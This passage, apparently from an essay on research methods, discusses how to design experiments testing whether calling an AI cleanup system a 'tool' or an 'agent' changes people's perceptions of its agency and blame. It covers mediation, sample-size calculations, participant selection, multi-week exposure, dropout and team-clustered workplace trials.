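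Pauketat and colleagues used a mediation analysis to suggest that perceived autonomy explained the rise in perceived harm, and they rightly called it exploratory. A stronger test would also vary the mediator. Half the readers of the tool and agent versions would receive a precise account of how Tidy plans and what it can do. If the metaphor works by changing how much agency people see, it should have less effect on readers who receive this account. To detect a difference of 0.2 between the metaphor's effects with and without the account, the researcher would need about 785 people in each of four groups, or 3,140 in total.

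The choice of participants also matters. Students are young and have little experience of deciding who pays for a lost database. Online panels are broader but can still be unrepresentative. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had a computer science degree or had taken a course in AI. Of the remaining participants, only 7 percent were over 60, and 89 percent had already used a chatbot. An experiment about access to company servers should recruit the managers and engineers who grant that access, and one about blame should recruit people who could serve on a jury.

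### Exposure over weeks

Most experiments on descriptions of AI last a single sitting. To study repeated exposure, a researcher could send two groups of participants a short newsletter about technology three times a week for six weeks. Both groups would get the same news, but the one item about AI in each issue would use humanlike wording for one group and plain wording for the other. Participants would answer questions about AI a week before the first issue, just after the last one, and a month later in a survey with no visible connection to the newsletter.

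Such a study could test whether small effects build up. Suppose each issue raised the agency readers attribute to AI by 0.02 standard deviations. After 18 issues, the total rise would be 0.17 if nine-tenths of the accumulated effect lasted from one issue to the next, but only 0.04 if half of it did. Detecting a rise of 0.17 would take about 540 people per group, and detecting a rise of 0.04 would take almost 10,000. A null result with 540 people per group would therefore be evidence against strong accumulation but would not rule out weak accumulation.

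People will drop out over six weeks. If 30 percent do, the researcher must recruit about 780 per group to finish with 540. Dropout would be a bigger problem if it differed between the groups, for example because people who dislike humanlike wording cancelled the newsletter. The researcher should therefore send the final survey to everyone, including those who stopped reading.

A workplace trial could measure what people do as well as what they say. A company introducing a cleanup system could present it to some teams as an AI tool and to others as an AI agent, with the same training, permissions and safeguards for all. The system's records would show how many folders staff let it access and how often they approved a deletion without looking at the list of files. Staff should work on copies of the files so that mistaken deletions don't destroy real data.

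Colleagues talk to one another, so the researcher would have to assign whole teams to a description. Members of a team tend to behave alike, which increases the required sample by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people in each team and ρ is the correlation between teammates. For teams of ten and a correlation of 0.05, detecting an effect of 0.2 would require about 570 people per group, or 57 teams, instead of 393 people.

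The records would also show whether a difference between the groups lasts. If the teams behave differently in the first week but alike after two months, their experience with the system has probably replaced their initial idea of it.
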